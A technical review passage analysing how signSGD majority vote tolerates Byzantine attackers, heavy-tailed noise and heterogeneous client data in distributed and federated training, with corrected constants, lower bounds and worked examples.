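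Larger batches fix this case. In a batch of up to 50 examples, a single value of 50 is enough to make the average positive. A batch of 7 has a 52% chance of containing at least one such value, and a batch of 20 has an 88% chance. Even without an assumption about the shape of the noise, Cantelli's inequality guarantees that $p$ exceeds one half when $S$ exceeds 1. The theorem still includes the assumption because $S$ falls below 1 near a stationary point unless the batch keeps growing.

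*Stochastic Sign Descent Methods* (Safaryan and Richtárik, 2019) takes the other example from earlier work. It has a model with two parameters and a dataset with two examples. With a batch of one, the sign of the gradient estimate is always (+, −) or (−, +), so every step raises one parameter and lowers the other by the same amount. Their sum never changes, so if it starts at 2, training can never reach the minimum, where both parameters are zero. The noise is symmetric, since each coordinate takes one of two values with equal probability, but it has two peaks. Throughout a region of the plane, $p$ is exactly one half. More workers do not help, because the majority vote is still (+, −) or (−, +).

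Safaryan and Richtárik conclude that $p > 1/2$ is the premise that matters and build their theory on it directly. They drop the requirements that the estimates be unbiased and the noise have bounded variance, and show that unimodal, symmetric noise is only one way to get $p$ above one half. Their condition is more general but harder to check, because nobody training a model knows the sign of each coordinate of the true gradient.

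To check the original premise, Bernstein and colleagues measured gradient distributions while training ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with a batch size of 128. For three randomly chosen weights at the start of epochs 0, 1 and 5 (an epoch is one pass through the data), all the distributions were close to symmetric with a single peak. They also appeal to the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent draws tend towards a Gaussian. That is a good argument for big batches of images, but measurements of three weights early in one training run are weak evidence for a premise about every coordinate at every step.

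### Small batches

When there are no attackers, convergence proofs largely no longer need the growing batch. In the same paper, Bernstein and colleagues proved that signSGD on a single machine converges with a batch of one if the noise is unimodal and symmetric. They expected the result to extend to the vote with attackers, but left the proof for future work. *Better Convergence Guarantees for Sign-Based Momentum Methods* (2025) credits them with a constant-batch result in a review of majority-vote methods, so the result is easy to misread as covering the vote. Safaryan and Richtárik did prove that the vote converges with small batches, but only if $p$ is above one half, and a worker that reverses its estimates violates that condition.

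Several papers report a noise floor, a term in the bound that does not shrink with longer training. *When and Why SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) gives this term as $2\lVert\sigma\rVert_1/\sqrt n$ for a fixed batch size $n$. In *Enhancing SignSGD*, Chen and Wang (2026) give a similar term, $\lVert\sigma\rVert_1/\sqrt n$, for unimodal symmetric noise and interpret it as a limit that more iterations cannot overcome.

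That interpretation goes too far, because Chen and Wang also prove that a second measure of the gradient goes to zero at a fixed batch size. This measure counts a noisy coordinate as its squared gradient divided by its noise, so the gradient also goes to zero, only more slowly. The floor therefore comes from their bound, not from the algorithm. Without the shape premise, the floor can be real. In the 50-or-−1 example, signSGD with batches of six or fewer tends to move the parameter the wrong way however long it runs.

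Small batches also hurt in practice. *Provable Benefit of SignGD* (2025) compares signSGD with ordinary SGD on a simplified problem in which some classes are far more common than others, as words are in text. SignSGD ended with a higher loss than SGD at batch sizes of 64 and 1,024, and a lower loss only at 32,768.

### Heavy-tailed noise

The theorem also assumes that the noise has a finite variance, and language models put that in doubt. Their gradients often show heavy-tailed noise, where extreme values are much more common than under a Gaussian. The tail index $r$ describes how heavy the tails are. Noise with finite variance has $r = 2$ in this convention, and smaller values allow more extreme outliers. *Free Heavy-Tailed Lunch for Muon* (2026) trained a language model with 70 million parameters on 1.4 billion tokens of web text and found noise consistent with an $r$ of about 1.5. Taken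 literally, this makes every $\sigma_i$ infinite and the 2019 bound empty. (Any finite dataset has a finite variance, but it can be too large for the bound to be of use.)

Heavy tails are less of a problem for the vote itself, because an outlier counts as only one vote. The result depends on how often noise pushes a value across zero, not how far. Kornilov, Zmushko and colleagues (2025) proved in *Sign Operator for Coping with Heavy-Tailed Noise* that the vote converges under heavy-tailed noise if the noise is unimodal and symmetric.

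If the gradients are averaged before taking the sign, the number needed to reach an average gradient size of ε at $r = 1.5$ grows like $1/\varepsilon^5$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^4$ for voting. Halving ε takes 32 times as many gradients with averaging and 16 times as many with voting. Averaging needs more because an occasional huge value dominates the mean. At this tail index, cutting the noise tenfold takes about 1,000 examples, compared with 100 for noise of finite variance.

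The assumption that the noise is symmetric is harder to drop. Kornilov and colleagues stress that for arbitrary noise, adding voters does not always make the majority more accurate. In *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026) do not assume symmetry and keep the batch size constant, but they analyse a single machine that takes the sign of a running average of gradients. Because the averaging happens before the sign is taken, rare large values that a vote would ignore still affect the result.

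None of these heavy-tail theorems includes attackers. The first half of the 2019 argument would carry over, since the formula for the expected share of correct votes contains $p$ and α but no variance. The second half, which turns that share into a convergence rate, would still need a new proof.

### The experiments of 2018

Bernstein and colleagues tested robustness in three settings. The simplest was a toy problem with a quadratic loss, 1,000 parameters and 27 workers. They added Gaussian noise to every gradient coordinate, so the noise assumption held by construction.

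The largest test trained ResNet-50, an image classifier, on ImageNet, a dataset of more than a million labelled photographs. Seven machines shared the training, and up to three sent the opposite of their own signs. The network still learned with three attackers, but training became slightly unstable at the learning rate chosen for the attack-free case. Lowering the rate fixed this, but someone running a real system would have to know it was under attack to make the same adjustment.

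These runs used Signum, which the theorem does not cover, and its momentum probably helped. With $\beta = 0.9$ and a gradient that changes slowly, the running average has about 4.4 times less noise than a single estimate. In the seven-worker example with $S = 0.2$, that would raise $p$ from 0.58 to 0.81. If the three attackers reverse their own running averages, the accuracy of the vote would rise from 52.5% to 63%.

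In a related run, Bernstein and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and the signal-to-noise ratio $S$ of every coordinate had fallen below 1.15 by roughly epoch 40 and stayed there. If the noise is Gaussian, an honest worker at that level gets the sign of each coordinate wrong at least 12% of the time. With three attackers out of seven workers, the bound on the chance of a wrong majority is $2.65/S$, which is above 1 for every coordinate, so the theorem explains little about any single vote late in such a run.

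The third test compared the vote with Multi-Krum, a variant of Krum that averages several of the vectors closest to their neighbours. Seven workers trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with batches of 64 and no momentum. Some attackers multiplied their gradient by −10, and others multiplied it by 10 and randomised the signs. The number of attackers Multi-Krum guards against must be set in advance, and with seven workers it can be at most two. With more than two attackers, Multi-Krum failed catastrophically, while the vote's performance declined gradually.

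This is an advantage if nobody knows how many workers are faulty, but the comparison favours the vote. Multi-Krum failed outside the range its guarantee covers. Within that range, the guarantee is meant to hold against attackers who can send any vector, whereas the vote's theorem covers only blind attackers, the only kind in the test.

### Attackers outside the theorem

Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that their adversarial model is not the most general one. They describe the vote as protection against "less malign faults such as network errors", and they warn in the proof that cooperating attackers who are not blind could control the vote. Mengoli and colleagues also say that the original paper acknowledged the gap. Bernstein and colleagues are less careful in the abstract, where they write that the vote is robust "when up to 50% of workers behave adversarially" and mention only in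 the next sentence that this refers to a particular class of adversaries.

The class of blind attackers excludes even some accidental faults. Suppose a broken machine sends +1 for every parameter in every round. It is not malicious and uses no information, but it does not fit the definition because its votes do not depend on its own gradient estimate. Wherever the true gradient is negative, it is wrong every time, which is worse than a machine that reverses noisy estimates. With 20 honest workers at $p = 0.58$, the correct sign leads by an average of 3.2 votes, so five such machines would on average outvote the honest workers in all of those coordinates. The theorem does cover a machine that sends random signs, so coverage depends on how a machine fails as well as on whether it is malicious.

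Akoun and Meyer (2022), in *signSGD: Fault-Tolerance to Blind and Byzantine Adversaries*, tried to extend the proof to attackers who see the other workers' gradients and coordinate their votes. In the worst case these attackers know the true sign and always oppose it, so the honest workers have to supply a majority of all votes by themselves. That requires $(1-\alpha)p > 1/2$, or

$$\alpha < 1 - \frac{1}{2p}.$$

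If honest workers are right with probability $p = 0.9$, the vote tolerates up to 44% attackers. At $p = 0.58$, it tolerates less than 14%. The theorem for blind attackers allows any share below 50% because those attackers are weaker than the ones in this proof.

Akoun and Meyer also claim not to need unimodal, symmetric noise, but their proof does not quite show this. They bound the chance of a wrong sign by $1/(2S^2)$, citing Chebyshev's inequality, but that inequality gives only $1/S^2$, and the extra factor of one half requires symmetry. Consider an estimate that is +1 four times out of five and −0.01 otherwise. Its $S$ is about 1.98, so their bound allows a wrong sign at most 13% of the time, but the sign is wrong 20% of the time. The error matters little, because using the correct inequality multiplies the noise term in their rate by $\sqrt2$ and does not change the condition on α.

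The attackers in Akoun and Meyer's experiments are weaker than those in their proof. They collect the honest workers' signs and, wherever they have enough votes, try to bring the total to zero instead of reversing it. The software used in the experiments treats the sign of zero as zero, so a successful attack leaves a parameter unchanged, while a reversal would push it the wrong way. Under this attack signSGD still learned to recognise handwritten digits, although its accuracy fell once more than 30% of workers were attackers. Signum's accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary distributed SGD even when almost half of the workers were attackers. Akoun and Meyer used the same random seed throughout and caution that more complex models and data might be harder for Signum.

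## Attackers who collude and know the true gradient

Attackers who know the true gradient can vote against its sign in every coordinate and every round, without the accidental correct votes that blind attackers cast.

### How accurate the honest workers have to be

Against such attackers, as Akoun and Meyer found in 2022, the vote is right on average only if

$$(1-\alpha)\,p > \tfrac12, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \alpha < 1-\frac{1}{2p}.$$

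Mengoli and colleagues derived the condition again in 2025. They defined more fully what the attackers know and argued that no attack is worse than sending the reverse of the true sign. *Election Coding for Distributed Learning* (2019) had already treated this attack as the worst case for the vote.

Mengoli and colleagues also show that their condition agrees with one that Jin and colleagues published in 2024, $B < (2p-1)H$. The right-hand side is the expected margin of correct over incorrect votes among the honest workers, so the attackers win on average once their number exceeds that margin.

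| Sign accuracy p | S, if noise is Gaussian | Attackers tolerated per 100 honest workers | Tolerated share α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | 0.1 | 8 | 7% |
| 0.55 | 0.13 | 10 | 9% |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 20 | 17% |
| 0.7 | 0.52 | 40 | 29% |
| 0.84 | 1 | 68 | 41% |
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 80 | 44% |
| 1 | no noise | 100 | 50% |

The share of attackers that the vote can tolerate depends on $p$, which varies by coordinate, so no single percentage applies to the whole model. If 20% of the workers are attackers, the vote is right on average in coordinates where $p$ is above 0.625 and wrong on average in the others.

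Akoun and Meyer remark that the vote fails less often as the number of workers grows, if α stays fixed. That is true only where the condition holds, because adding workers makes the average outcome more certain, whether it is right or wrong. In the earlier example of 20 honest workers with $p = 0.58$ and 5 attackers, the majority is right about 34% of the time because the honest workers occasionally agree by luck. With 2,000 honest workers and 500 attackers, the honest margin averages about 317 votes and rarely strays more than 100 from that, so the attackers win almost every time.

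### Whether this is the strongest attack

Mengoli and colleagues state as a theorem that attackers do the most damage to the loss when they all vote against the true sign. They argue that attackers can change the direction of a step but not its size, so their best attack is to flip as many signs as possible.

For a single vote in a single coordinate this is correct, because one more wrong vote can never turn a wrong result into a right one. If any strategy produces a wrong majority, voting against the true sign would have produced it too. This holds even if the attackers see every honest vote before casting their own.

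The claim about the loss is stronger, and it can fail even in one step. Suppose $x = y$ at the current parameters and the loss nearby behaves like $a(x+y) + \tfrac{c}{2}(x-y)^2$, with $a$ and $c$ positive. Both gradient coordinates equal $a$. If the attackers reverse both signs, the loss rises by $2a\eta$. If they reverse only one, $x$ and $y$ move apart and the loss rises by $2c\eta^2$, which is more whenever $c\eta$ exceeds $a$. Full reversal is therefore the worst attack only while the gradient is large compared with the learning rate times the curvature, so it may not be the worst near a stationary point.

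Over many rounds, attackers who win every vote and always reverse the gradient turn gradient descent into gradient ascent, so the loss rises to a nearby local maximum and stays there. Attackers could instead let the loss fall for a few rounds in order to reach a higher maximum beyond the dip. Mengoli and colleagues rule this out by assuming that attackers do not know future values of the loss. That assumption offers little protection in practice, since anyone with similar data can estimate the loss at parameters the model has not reached yet.

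The convergence argument does not depend on the stronger claim. It adds up the expected progress of each round, using the highest possible chance of a wrong majority in each coordinate, and unanimous opposition attains that maximum. Where the condition on α holds, no long-term plan can make a wrong vote more likely. The condition therefore remains valid, although "strongest attack" is the wrong name for what Mengoli and colleagues proved.

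### The constants in the published rate

Mengoli and colleagues keep the set-up of the theorem for blind attackers, including a batch size $n$ equal to the number of rounds $K$. Their convergence rate should differ from the earlier one only in the factor that multiplies the noise term, which was $1/(1-2\alpha)$ for blind attackers. But the theorem and the last line of its proof give different factors:

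$$\text{theorem: } \frac14\cdot\frac{\sqrt{(1-\alpha)p}}{(1-\alpha)p-\frac12} \qquad\qquad \text{proof: } \frac14\cdot\frac{\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\big(p-\frac12\big)}{(1-\alpha)p-\frac12}$$

The factor of one quarter is also wrong. The proof first uses Cantelli's inequality, which gives

$$\Pr[\text{wrong majority}] \;\le\; \frac{1}{2\sqrt M}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{(1-\alpha)\,p(1-p)}}{(1-\alpha)p-\frac12}.$$

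The paper's lemma on sign accuracy then says that $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ is at most $2(p-\tfrac12)/S$. The 2 cancels the one half in front, which leaves

$$\Pr[\text{wrong majority}] \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\big(p-\frac12\big)}{(1-\alpha)p-\frac12}\cdot\frac{1}{S\sqrt M}.$$

The case with no attackers supports the correction, because the new theorem and the earlier one by Bernstein and colleagues then describe the same system and should agree. The corrected factor is 1 in that case, which matches the earlier result. With the extra factor of a quarter, the new theorem would be four times better than the old one.

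With 20% attackers, the corrected factor grows quickly as $p$ falls towards the limit of 0.625, where it becomes infinite. It is 3.0 at $p = 0.7$, 6.7 at $p = 0.65$ and 29 at $p = 0.63$. For blind attackers it would be 1.67 at all these values of $p$.

Even with the constant corrected, the rate has a larger problem because it treats $p$ as a fixed number. The value of $p$ depends on the gradient, which training is meant to make small.

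### Why the tolerated share shrinks during training

As training nears a stationary point, the true gradient shrinks while the noise usually does not. $S$ therefore falls towards zero, $p$ towards one half, and the tolerated share $1-1/(2p)$ towards zero. This means that a system may fail with 5% attackers late in training even if it withstood 40% in the first rounds.

In a remark, Mengoli and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that Byzantine fault tolerance stops when gradients become small relative to the noise, and conclude that a proof needs conditions on how accurate the gradient estimates are. The only such condition in their theorem is the one on $p$. This loss of tolerance probably matters in practice. In the later epochs of Bernstein and colleagues' ResNet-18 run, $S$ was below 1.15 everywhere. If the noise was Gaussian, the vote could have tolerated at most 43% attackers on any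 coordinate, and fewer where $S$ was lower.

How small can the gradient get before the attackers take over? The following answer is an original calculation, not a result from any of these papers. When $S$ is below 1.15, Gauss's inequality guarantees that $p$ is at least $\tfrac12 + S/(2\sqrt3)$. Putting this into the condition $(1-\alpha)p > \tfrac12$ and solving for $S$ gives

$$S > \frac{\sqrt3\,\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

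The formula works for α up to 0.4, where the threshold reaches 1.15. For larger α, the other half of Gauss's bound applies. Gaussian noise is less harmful than the worst case that Gauss's bound allows, so its thresholds are lower.

| Attackers' share α | Vote safe on average if S exceeds (Gauss bound) | Same, for Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 10% | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 20% | 0.43 | 0.32 |
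| 30% | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| 40% | 1.15 | 0.97 |

With a batch of $n$ examples, the noise in coordinate $i$ is $\sigma_i/\sqrt n$, so $S = |g_i|\sqrt n/\sigma_i$. The guarantee therefore runs out when

$$|g_i| \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt3\,\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt n}.$$

This is an error floor of order $\alpha/\sqrt n$ that does not depend on the number of workers. Consider a model with one parameter and the loss $x^2/2$, whose gradient is $x$. Let each example add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and let 20% of a very large number of workers be attackers. When $x$ is above 0.32, the majority votes correctly and $x$ falls. When $x$ is between 0 and 0.32, the attackers win the vote and $x$ rises. Training therefore gets stuck around 0.32 instead of reaching the best value, zero. A batch of 100 lowers the sticking point to 0.032, but using ten times as many workers would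 not change it.

The same approach gives a bound for a whole training run. In each coordinate, the size of the gradient times the chance of a wrong majority determines the expected damage. Using Cantelli's inequality where the honest workers are ahead, and assuming that the vote always fails where they are not, this product is at most

$$\frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt n}\left[\frac{\sqrt3\,\alpha}{1-\alpha} + \frac{\sqrt3}{2\sqrt{(1-\alpha)M}}\right]$$

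for α up to 0.3. Adding up the rounds as in the proof for blind attackers, with the same learning rate, then gives

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\mathbb E\lVert g_k\rVert_1 \;\le\; \frac32\sqrt{\frac{\lVert L\rVert_1(f_0-f^*)}{K}} \;+\; \frac{\lVert\sigma\rVert_1}{\sqrt n}\left[\frac{2\sqrt3\,\alpha}{1-\alpha} + \sqrt{\frac{3}{(1-\alpha)M}}\,\right].$$

More rounds reduce the first term and more workers reduce the last, but only a larger batch reduces the middle one. With 20% attackers, going from 25 workers to 2,500 cuts the second term in the brackets from 0.39 to 0.04 but leaves the first at 0.87.

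This bound needs no assumption about $p$ beyond what Gauss's inequality provides. It also shows why the published theorem uses a growing batch. If $n$ equals $K$, the floor shrinks like $1/\sqrt K$ and training approaches a stationary point, even against omniscient attackers. The floor does not shrink this way when $n$ is fixed, as it must be on a phone with a few hundred examples.

### How much better another rule could do

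The error floor may not be a defect of voting, since Yin and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid an error of order $\alpha/\sqrt n$ when each worker holds $n$ examples.

Yin and colleagues consider estimating the mean of a Gaussian when each worker is Byzantine with probability α. There are two possible Gaussians, with means close enough that most of the area under their curves overlaps. If the first is the true one, the attackers send values from the region where the second curve is higher, and if the second is true they do the opposite. When the means are close enough, the attackers can make up the difference between the curves exactly. The server then receives the same mixture of messages in both cases, so no calculation on those messages can tell the two Gaussians apart. Yin and colleagues show that the means can be at least $2\alpha\sigma/((1-\alpha)\sqrt n)$ apart and still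 be indistinguishable in this way. The factor $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ also appears in the vote's floor.

Suppose that the noise is Gaussian and the true gradient is either $+m$ or $-m$. Working through Yin and colleagues' construction shows that the attackers can hide which it is as long as $\Phi(m\sqrt n/\sigma)$ is at most $1/(2(1-\alpha))$, where Φ gives the probability that a standard Gaussian falls below a value. Since $\Phi(m\sqrt n/\sigma)$ is the sign accuracy $p$, the attackers can do this exactly when the vote's condition fails. With Gaussian noise and very many workers, the vote therefore finds the correct sign whenever any rule could find it from one round of messages, even if the workers sent full-precision gradients.

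Over a whole run, the vote compares much less favourably with the lower bound. In Yin and colleagues' setting, $n$ counts all the data a worker ever has, whereas in signSGD it counts one batch, and the worker draws a new batch every round. Over 10,000 rounds, a worker with plenty of data sees $10{,}000\,n$ examples, and the lower bound for that many examples is 100 times smaller. The vote cannot reach it because the server uses only the current round's votes to decide each update.

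This limitation applies to every rule without a memory. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) consider all methods for which shuffling the workers' identities in each round does not change the output. This class includes the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and the vote without momentum. They prove that for any such method there is a strongly convex problem on which the loss stays above its minimum by an amount of order $\alpha\sigma^2/\mu$, however long training runs. Here σ is the noise in a worker's gradient and μ measures how sharply the loss curves upward.

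A made-up example shows why it matters whether the server remembers past rounds. Suppose the true gradient is 0, honest workers all report 0, and the 1% who are attackers all report 10. Now suppose instead that every worker is honest, but each estimate is 10 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise, so the true gradient is 0.1. In any single round, the server receives roughly the same reports in both cases. Records kept over many rounds would distinguish them, because the 10s always come from the same workers in the first case and from different ones in the second.

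The example also explains why the two lower bounds seem to conflict. The noise in the second world has a standard deviation of about 1, so the attackers have hidden an error of 0.1, or $\sqrt\alpha$ standard deviations. The vote's floor is proportional to α, which would be only about 0.01. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) points out that the better dependence on α comes from stronger assumptions about the noise. If the noise merely has bounded variance, the errors of the median and the trimmed mean also grow with $\sqrt\alpha$. For the vote, the stronger assumption is that the noise is symmetric with a single peak, which excludes noise that is usually 0 and occasionally 10.

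Karimireddy and colleagues prove that a method with memory can avoid the lower bound if, for example, workers send momentum instead of single gradients. This requires the attackers to be the same workers throughout. If different workers can be Byzantine in every round, the lower bound applies to all algorithms. Federated learning falls between these cases because a server that samples new phones each round may seldom hear from the same one twice.

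### The experiments with handwritten digits

Mengoli and colleagues tested their result on MNIST, dividing its 60,000 training images of handwritten digits among 27 workers. The attackers voted privately to estimate the true sign, then all sent the opposite. The paper reports one run for each setting.

| Batch size per worker | Rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 500 | no convergence above 33% attackers |
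| 256 | 200 | no convergence at 48% attackers |
| 512 | 200 | convergence even at 48% attackers |

Counting votes explains most of this. A share of 48% means 13 attackers and 14 honest workers. A correct majority needs 14 of the 27 votes, so every honest worker has to be right. The condition on the average is $14p > 13.5$, or $p$ above 0.96. All 14 are right in only 23% of votes if $p$ is 0.9, and in 87% if it is 0.99. A share of 33% means 9 attackers and 18 honest workers, so four honest workers can be wrong and $p$ only has to exceed 0.75.

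The same count predicts how much the batch size has to grow. For Gaussian noise, $p = 0.75$ corresponds to $S = 0.67$ and $p = 0.96$ to $S = 1.8$, which is 2.7 times higher. Because $S$ grows with the square root of the batch size, the batch has to be about seven times larger. If a batch of 64 is just large enough for 9 attackers, 13 attackers should require about 460. In the experiments, the change occurs between 256 and 512. This agreement is encouraging but partly lucky, because $S$ differs between coordinates and changes during training, and the paper does not show exactly how many attackers it takes for a batch of 64 to fail.

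These results are weak evidence that the vote withstands 48% attackers in general. The runs with a batch of 512 processed about 102,000 examples per worker, compared with 32,000 for the batch of 64, so they had more data as well as less noise. A batch of 512 is nearly a quarter of the roughly 2,200 images each worker held. The learning rate was 0.0001, so in 200 rounds the votes could move a parameter by at most 0.02. The runs therefore cover only an early part of training, when gradients are large and honest workers agree. They also used momentum of 0.9, which the theorem does not cover.

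The attackers were also weaker than in the theorem, since they had to estimate the true gradient. If 13 attackers each have a sign accuracy of 0.58, their private vote is right only about 72% of the time, and in the remaining coordinates they help the honest workers. Mengoli and colleagues also ran a smaller test in which the attackers could compute the true gradient, using a quadratic loss with 1,000 parameters and Gaussian noise. They tried batches of 1 and 500 and a batch that grew with the round number, and found that batch size affected convergence there as well. With 13 attackers, the 14 honest workers must all be right to win the vote, which happens half the time when $S$ is about 1.7. Each coordinate should therefore stall at a gradient of about 1.7 with a batch of 1, and at about 0.07 with a batch of 500.

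### Hiding in the spread of honest gradients

Attackers can also exploit disagreement among honest workers under other rules. In the best-known example, from *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019), attackers send values that lie within the normal spread of honest values but all lean in the same direction. Earlier defences could miss this attack because they looked for outliers. They were designed on the assumption that an attacker has to send values far from the honest ones to do harm.

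Their recipe works on one coordinate at a time:

1. The attackers estimate the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the honest values, using only the data of the workers they control.
2. They count how many honest workers they need on their side for a majority.
3. They choose the largest $z$ for which that many honest workers are likely to lie beyond $\mu + z\sigma$.
4. They all send $\mu + z\sigma$.

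The attackers' value becomes the median if enough honest workers lie beyond it. With 24 attackers among 50 workers, two honest workers are enough for a majority of 26. Baruch and colleagues calculate that $z$ can then be 1.75, which leaves 4% of a Gaussian beyond it, and say that this works with high probability. But they divided the two workers by all 50, when only 26 are honest. On average, one of those 26 lies beyond 1.75σ, and the chance that at least two do is about 28%. Dividing by 26 gives a $z$ of about 1.4. The error overstates how large $z$ can be, but the idea still works.

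Step 2 uses the same count that decides a majority vote, except that the attackers need enough honest values on the wrong side of zero, rather than beyond their own values as with the median. Attackers can therefore reverse the sign of any gradient smaller than the distance by which they can move the median. They also don't need to choose $z$ when attacking the vote.

In the main experiment on CIFAR-10, Baruch and colleagues let about 20% of 51 workers shift every parameter by one standard deviation. Without an attack, the model reached 59.6% accuracy. The attack reduced accuracy by 66% under Krum, by 45% under the trimmed mean, and by 52% under Bulyan, which combines the two. Plain averaging did best, with a reduction of 28%, because the honest values diluted the small shift. Krum did worst because it uses one worker's message in full and favours messages like the attackers', which are close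 to the mean in every coordinate. Under Krum, even 5% attackers reduced accuracy by a third.

These experiments did not test signSGD, but the condition on $p$ gives an idea of what to expect. If 12 of 51 workers are attackers, the other 39 need a sign accuracy above 0.65, which for Gaussian noise means $S$ above 0.4. The attackers would control the direction of every coordinate with a lower $S$. How much this would reduce accuracy depends on how much of the gradient lies in such coordinates, which the experiments did not measure.

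*Fall of Empires* describes a more direct attack in which attackers send the negative of the average honest gradient, multiplied by a number ε. With 12 attackers and 13 honest workers, training with the median failed for positive ε. Under majority vote, the size of ε would not matter, since every positive value produces the same signs.

Both attacks gain strength over many rounds because the attackers' errors always point the same way, whereas honest workers' errors change direction from round to round. In a single round, a shift of one standard deviation cannot be distinguished from chance. Karimireddy and colleagues ran Baruch and colleagues' attack on CIFAR-10 with 5 attackers among 25 workers, and without momentum every robust rule they tried lost a significant amount of accuracy.

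## When honest clients hold different data

In the convergence proofs so far, every honest worker estimates the same true gradient, so only noise can make an honest worker vote the wrong way. In federated learning, each client has its own data and therefore its own gradient. The true gradient is the average of the honest clients' gradients, and a client that computes its own gradient exactly can still vote against the sign of that average.

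Suppose three honest clients have gradients of +10, −1 and −1 in some coordinate. The mean is about +2.7, so the parameter should go down. But the vote is 2 to 1 for minus, so the parameter goes up, even though there is no attacker or noise. Adding clients in the same proportions does not help, because 300 clients would vote 200 to 100 for the wrong sign.

Larger batches protect the vote against noise, but they worsen the problem caused by differences in clients' data. If each client's estimate has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10, the first client votes plus 84% of the time and the other two each vote plus 46% of the time, so the majority is right 63% of the time. With batches 100 times larger, the standard deviation falls to 1 and the majority is right only 29% of the time.

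### Where training ends up

Chen and colleagues proved a bound on the average size of the gradient during training with majority vote, without assuming anything about how the clients' data differ. One part of the bound shrinks as training gets longer, but two other parts do not. One of these comes from noise in the median, and the other is twice the average gap between the expected median and the mean of the clients' gradients.

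An upper bound doesn't prove that training gets stuck, so they also constructed a case where it does, a variant of the earlier example with three workers. With the losses $x^2/2$, $(x-1)^2/2$ and $(x-5)^2/2$, the vote settles at $x = 1$, where the mean gradient is still −1, although the average loss is lowest at $x = 2$. The gap between the median and mean gradients is exactly 1 at every $x$, so the remaining error is as large as the gap.

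The same problem appeared in a small neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits. Each of five machines held 100 images, covering only one or two of the ten digits. Training stalled while the gradient was still large when every machine used all its images in every round, but the gradient became small when the machines used random samples of their images. In a second test, with the full dataset spread over ten machines, the vote without noise had very poor accuracy on both training and test images.

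### Adding noise on purpose

Clients can also add noise deliberately, as Chen and colleagues propose. Each client adds noise of standard deviation $b$ to every coordinate of its gradient and then sends the sign. A client with a gradient of +10 will then vote plus much more reliably than a client with a gradient of +1. When the noise is much larger than the gradients, the chance of a plus vote exceeds one half by an amount roughly proportional to the gradient. The size of the gradient therefore influences the vote again, although each client still sends only one bit per coordinate.

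They prove that the expected median of the noisy gradients differs from the true mean by an amount of order $D^2/b$, where $D$ is the largest difference between two clients' gradients and $b$ is the noise level. Any fixed noise level leaves some gap, so their convergence proof needs noise that grows with the length of training. With that noise, halving the average squared gradient takes about 16 times as many rounds, compared with four times for ordinary SGD.

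They expect a fixed noise level to be enough in practice, partly because a large network that classifies every example well has small gradients on all of them, so gradients differ little between clients. They also admit that the noise in their experiment was too weak to close the gap, and suggest that it may have helped by increasing exploration during training.

*Stochastic-Sign SGD for Federated Learning with Theoretical Guarantees* builds the randomness into the vote itself. A client with gradient $g$ in some coordinate sends

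$$+1 \text{ with probability } \frac{b+g}{2b}, \qquad -1 \text{ with probability } \frac{b-g}{2b},$$

where $b$ is at least as large as any honest client's gradient there. This is the same as adding noise spread evenly between $-b$ and $b$ and then taking the sign. A client's vote is now $g/b$ on average, so the average total of the honest votes is exactly the sum of their gradients divided by $b$, which always has the right sign.

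In the three-client example with $b = 10$, the first client always votes plus, and each of the other two votes plus 45% of the time. The majority is wrong only if both vote minus, which happens 30% of the time, so it is right about 70% of the time. With $b = 100$ it is right only 52% of the time, because all three clients vote almost at random. The best choice of $b$ is therefore the largest honest gradient, but no client knows its value.

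Adding clients now also helps. With 300 clients in the same proportions and $b = 10$, the correct sign leads by 80 votes on average. Random variation is typically about 14 votes, so the majority is almost always right.

Jin, Liu and colleagues tested an extreme case in *Sign-Based Gradient Descent With Heterogeneous Data*, the 2024 journal version of the same work. Each client's loss was a multiple of one standard test function, and 70% of the clients had a negative multiple, so their gradients always pointed the wrong way. Because the other 30% had large positive multiples, the average loss was still the test function. The ordinary vote was wrong every time and training failed, while training with the stochastic sign at $b = 100$ converged.

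### How many attackers the vote tolerates

When clients differ, a single sign accuracy $p$ no longer describes all of them. Jin and colleagues use an average instead. For one coordinate, let $e$ be the probability that an honest client sends the wrong sign, averaged over the $H$ honest clients. If $e$ is below one half and there are no attackers, they prove that

$$\Pr[\text{wrong majority}] \;\le\; \big[4e(1-e)\big]^{H/2}.$$

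Some honest clients can send the wrong sign every time, as long as enough others are right to keep the average probability of a wrong sign, $e$, below one half. In the three-client example, $e$ is 0.67 under the ordinary vote and 0.37 under the stochastic sign with $b = 10$.

Now let $B$ attackers always vote against the true sign. The first condition in their theorem is

$$B < (1-2e)\,H.$$

With 31 honest clients and $e = 0.4$, the right-hand side is 6.2, so the vote tolerates at most 6 attackers. The limit is again the average number by which correct votes exceed wrong ones among the honest clients.

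If every honest client has the same sign accuracy $p$, then $e = 1-p$ and the condition becomes $B < (2p-1)H$, the same limit as for colluding attackers who know the true gradient.

The theorem also requires an upper bound on the chance of a wrong majority to be less than one half. With 31 honest clients and $e = 0.4$, that bound is $0.96^{15.5} \approx 0.53$ even without attackers, so the theorem guarantees nothing and six attackers is only an upper limit. The bound drops below one half once there are 34 honest clients.

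The bound is loose, however. If all 31 clients are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the majority is right 87% of the time without attackers and 52% of the time with six attackers.

When clients are not equally accurate, meeting the first condition may not be enough. Suppose 18 of the 31 clients are always right, 10 are always wrong and 3 are wrong 80% of the time. The average is still 0.4. But if those last three are all wrong, which happens 51% of the time, six attackers have 19 of the 37 votes on their side. (The journal version removes the second condition for a variant in which the server carries forward what it loses when it compresses the vote total.)

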